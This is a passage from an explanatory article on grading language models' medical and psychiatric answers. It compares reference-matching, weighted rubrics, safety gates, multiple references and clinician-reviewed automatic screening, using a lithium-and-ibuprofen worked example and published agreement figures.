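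To check GPT-4's grading, three physicians labelled 402 statements. Pairs of physicians agreed on 83.2% of them (kappa 0.70), and GPT-4 matched the majority vote on 83.0%. A majority vote is more consistent than one physician's opinion, so it was slightly easier for GPT-4 to match. Splitting and labelling the answers took about 50 hours. At that rate, converting the 1,503 open-ended references in PsychiatryBench would take about 375 hours.

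Some later tools split the model's text instead. McKinney and colleagues describe two, ACUEval for summaries and VeriFact for documents such as discharge summaries. Both tools check each statement against the source text. Like precision, they would count the ibuprofen and the sensible advice in answer E as unsupported, so someone would still have to decide which unsupported statements are harmful.

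### Rubrics with negative points

A rubric writer can decide in advance which advice should lose points and list it in the rubric. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria.

According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, a judge model reads the whole conversation and rules on one criterion at a time. Unlike the judge in PsychiatryBench, it can therefore see what the patient said. The score is:

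score = points from all criteria met, positive and negative / total positive points available

A bad enough answer can score below zero, though the average over the benchmark is clipped to between 0 and 1.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians agreeing with each other. Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. These figures cover only 34 general criteria, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands written for individual conversations.

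The odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This is mildly encouraging because case writers can add missing facts but can't settle medical controversies. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach in law and finance. Professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. When two experts independently marked answers to 101 tasks, their kappa was 0.589. The judges GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had average kappas of 0.605 and 0.603 with the experts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.535. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Their slightly higher kappas aren't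 evidence that they are better than the experts, because the experts were slightly ahead on macro-F1.

That result means a model can apply a criterion about as consistently as a professional can, but it doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. Another expert reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but reviewing listed criteria is easier than noticing missing ones.

OpenAI has since released a harder test, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the test's examples come from doctors trying to expose models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it.

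Longer answers also tend to score higher on rubrics, since each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 cases. The detailed answers were typically three to four times as long as the concise ones, and both models' scores rose with length. Negative points discourage padding only if the padding contains an error listed in the rubric.

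The wording of the criteria matters too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined three clinical benchmarks and found flaws throughout their rubrics. One flaw is bundling, where a single criterion contains several requirements. The lithium plan has one such criterion, "Ask about suicidal thoughts and agree on a safety plan." An answer that includes asking about suicidal thoughts but omits the safety plan would get 0 from a strict grader and full marks from a lenient one. If the criterion were split in two, the answer would get half marks from either grader.

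### Scoring the lithium answers again

Suppose the eight elements of the expert's plan become eight criteria worth 5 points each, for a total of 40. The criterion for the new drug accepts either quetiapine or lamotrigine. A ninth criterion takes off 10 points for recommending ibuprofen without arranging further lithium tests.

Answer A, with the ibuprofen, gets (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%. Answer B, with lamotrigine, gets 40/40, or 100%. The table's last column adds a safety gate, under which any critical error fails the plan. Here the critical errors are the ibuprofen and the failure to ask about suicide.

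| Answer | F1 against the expert's plan | Rubric score | Rubric with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds ibuprofen | 0.94 | 75% | Fail |
| B: lamotrigine instead of quetiapine | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |
| C: no suicide question or safety plan | 0.93 | 87.5% | Fail |
| D: doesn't involve the husband | 0.93 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| E: adds sleep, exercise and alcohol advice | 0.84 | 100% | 100% |

The rubric puts A last instead of first and stops penalizing B and E. But C and D still tie because the criteria have equal weights, so a plan that could poison someone gets a fairly high score of 75%.

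As with F1, the penalty shrinks in longer plans. With 20 criteria, the ibuprofen would lower the score only to 90%. PRBench reserves weights of −8 to −10 for errors severe enough to make an answer invalid or harmful, but half its rubrics have 16 or more criteria, so an otherwise good answer could often contain one such error and still score well.

### The safety gate

A gate prevents good advice from compensating for a dangerous error. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, physicians listed safety-critical errors for each case, and an answer that contains any of them earns no points. The hardest part of the benchmark is a set of 365 laboratory reports from which the model must work out what the problem is. Of the 2,992 criteria for these reports, 715 describe critical errors.

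The ten tested models rarely made the listed errors, triggering about 4.5% of the available penalty points on average, but they earned only 16% of the points for clinical recommendations. A gate that checks only for harmful additions would pass nearly all of these answers, including many that don't tell the doctor what to do, and it would also pass an empty answer.

A gate therefore also has to cover dangerous omissions. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* suggests that the case writer list these before seeing any answers, along with unacceptable actions, time limits and acceptable alternatives. A grader then flags any answer that recommends something contraindicated, omits an essential safety step or escalates too late.

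Such a gate could have caught both flawed answers that scored 90 in PsychiatryBench. For the woman with the dental abscess, the time limit might be "arranges definitive dental treatment without waiting for the phobia to improve". For the man with delusional disorder, the essential step would be to assess now whether he might harm himself or a neighbour. Neither criterion requires the model to use the textbook's wording or preferred treatment.

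The same proposal keeps the flag separate from the score, because averaging in a zero for a failed plan could hide the failure again. A clinician can't miss a count such as "5 failures in 100".

Zhao and colleagues also checked their automatic grader against three physicians on 1,296 judgements. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.930 overall, compared with an average of 0.904 for the physicians when each was tested against the others. On critical errors, the criteria that control the gate, the grader scored slightly lower than the physicians (0.906 versus 0.930), but the difference is within the margin of error. All the answers came from one model, and the cases were Chinese laboratory reports, which leave less room for interpretation than a psychiatric history.

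### Accepting more than one answer

Negative points and gates don't help when a sound plan differs from the reference. The simplest remedy is to collect references from several experts, score the candidate answer against each and keep the highest score. Translation researchers have long done something similar with BLEU, which can compare a machine translation with several human translations of the same sentence.

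The benefit depends on how many good plans there are. Suppose psychiatrists are equally likely to choose any of three sound treatments for a patient, and k of them write references independently. The chance that at least one reference contains the treatment a sound answer recommends is:

chance of a match = 1 − (2/3)^k

This is 33% with one reference, 70% with three and 87% with five. The first few additional references help most, but each one takes another psychiatrist's time on every case.

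The experts could instead agree on a list of acceptable options, as in the criterion for quetiapine or lamotrigine. Manes and colleagues did this for high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Under their statement, treatment should include either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two types of blood pressure drug, "but not both". That exclusion matters because if a grader merely pooled the advice from several references, a model could collect points by recommending every drug in them at once.

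Comparing an answer with several references makes its score fairer if the answer is unusual, but doesn't help catch unsafe answers. The plan with ibuprofen would still match its closest reference almost perfectly. No study seems to have tested whether extra references bring scores for psychiatric plans closer to psychiatrists' opinions.

### Automatic screening with clinician review

Because clinicians can't read every answer, an automatic grader screens them all and flags the ones most likely to be dangerous. Clinicians then review every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

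Suppose the grader flags 100 of 1,000 management plans, and clinicians find that 40 of those are dangerous. They also read 150 of the 900 unflagged plans, chosen at random, and find three more dangerous ones. The estimated number that the grader missed is:

missed plans = 900 × 3/150 = 18

So about 58 plans are dangerous, and the grader caught 40 of them, or 69%. At two minutes per plan, the clinicians spend about eight hours, compared with 33 hours for reading everything. The estimate is rough, since finding three in 150 is consistent with about 4 to 50 missed plans. But without the random sample, the grader would appear to have caught every dangerous plan. Mixing the two groups would hide which plans the grader flagged, so the flags wouldn't influence the clinicians.

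McKinney and colleagues recommend having people check a sample of a judge's assessments, with agreement between the human reviewers as the baseline. They also advise using the same judge throughout a study, ideally one from a different model family than the systems under test.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a mixture, which includes both versions of HealthBench, automatic monitors on real health conversations, and a panel of physicians that compared model answers with physicians' answers (3,500 reviewed responses). The share of responses the monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The announcement doesn't give the monitors' miss rate, so the fall could partly reflect errors they don't detect.

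It would also help to know in advance which answers need a second clinician. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where physicians would disagree from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Their predictions ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.58), compared with 50% for guessing. For now, it is probably safer to have two clinicians read every flagged plan.

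### Errors that nobody foresaw

The main objection to rubrics is that their writers can't anticipate every dangerous addition. If nobody had thought of ibuprofen, there would be no ninth criterion, answer A would get 100%, and the gate wouldn't catch the ibuprofen either.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show that this happens in practice. They took answers written by the model o3 and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an omission. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and *LiveMedBench* (2026), in which a language model writes the rubrics. The two versions often got the same score. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high did not change the score. The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the relevant fact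 and worst when the error was an addition that no criterion covered.

Criteria can be made broader, such as "recommends a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient takes". This covers ibuprofen and many other drugs, but the grader has to determine which interactions are dangerous. Farrow and colleagues measured this trade-off on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers. With a general rubric, success depended heavily on which model did the grading. With more specific rubrics, the graders performed more similarly because the rubric supplied the facts. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, the share of the hardest pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

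A rubric can contain both kinds of criterion. Every dangerous plan that clinicians find in the random sample can also become a new criterion, provided that somebody then re-scores the earlier models.

Another option is to check the answer's claims against medical sources in a separate step. Farrow and colleagues found that this step and criteria aimed at known types of error each caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

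When dangerous plans are rare, most of the plans a broad check flags may be safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and a broad check catches 18 of them but also flags 98 (10%) of the 980 safe plans. As a gate, the check would wrongly fail those 98 plans. If it were used for screening instead, clinicians would read the 116 flagged plans rather than all 1,000. Broad checks therefore suit screening, while gates need narrow criteria.

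### Who decides what is critical?

A gate fails an answer based on a clinical opinion, so the grade can depend on who gives that opinion. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, assess 117 of the inserted errors, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, the error was judged likely to change the patient's diagnosis or management. But the two reviewers agreed on only 81 of the 117 errors (69.2%), barely more than the 68.4% expected by chance (kappa of about 0.03).

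Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, and most of the disagreement involved four of the 13 types of error. Both reviewers still considered about 76 of the errors significant, and a pass/fail gate could include those without much argument. The 36 on which the reviewers split are a problem, because a gate based on one reviewer's judgments would fail answers that a gate based on the other's would pass.

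The best reply is to let only a few errors fail an answer outright. Wu and colleagues required a unanimous vote for severe errors, and that rule would work here too. Disputed errors can lower the score instead. If the author also publishes the list of failing errors and reports failures separately from scores, a psychiatrist who disagrees with one item can remove it and recount the failures.

The same complaint applies to point values. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench's authors for writing and weighting criteria without a transparent rationale, and it generates rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. Zhao and colleagues link each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a source. A source can show that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, but the rubric's writers still have to judge whether an answer that recommends ibuprofen should lose 10 points or 20.

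### Can the grader recognize the harm?

Negative points and gates work only if the grader notices the error. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) considers a model that reviews patients' records before an anaesthetic and might overlook earlier treatment with bleomycin, a cancer drug that can make an anaesthetic dangerous. A gate could cap the score whenever the model misses a critical risk, but the cap won't apply if the judge misses the bleomycin too.

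The choice of judge can also change how many failures a test finds. Inspect Evals re-ran part of HealthBench on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using the 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on.

| Model under test | Error rate in HealthBench's paper | Error rate with GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (newer version in the re-run) | 8% | 19.4% |

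The standard errors in the re-run are just under 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap. The judge is the most likely cause. A gate built on these criteria would fail about twice as many answers with one judge as with the other.

Specific criteria make the grader's task easier. A model can apply "recommends ibuprofen or a similar painkiller without further lithium tests" just by reading the plan, without knowing that combining these painkillers with lithium is dangerous. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which often repeated a clinician's harmful suggestions when it gave advice, might apply such a criterion well enough.

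Researchers can also use Farrow and colleagues' method to measure a grader's miss rate before relying on it. They could insert the ibuprofen advice into 100 sound plans for patients on lithium and count how many the grader fails. If it fails 95, its miss rate for that error is about 5%. The test covers only the errors that researchers think to insert, so clinicians would still have to read a random sample of the plans the grader passes.
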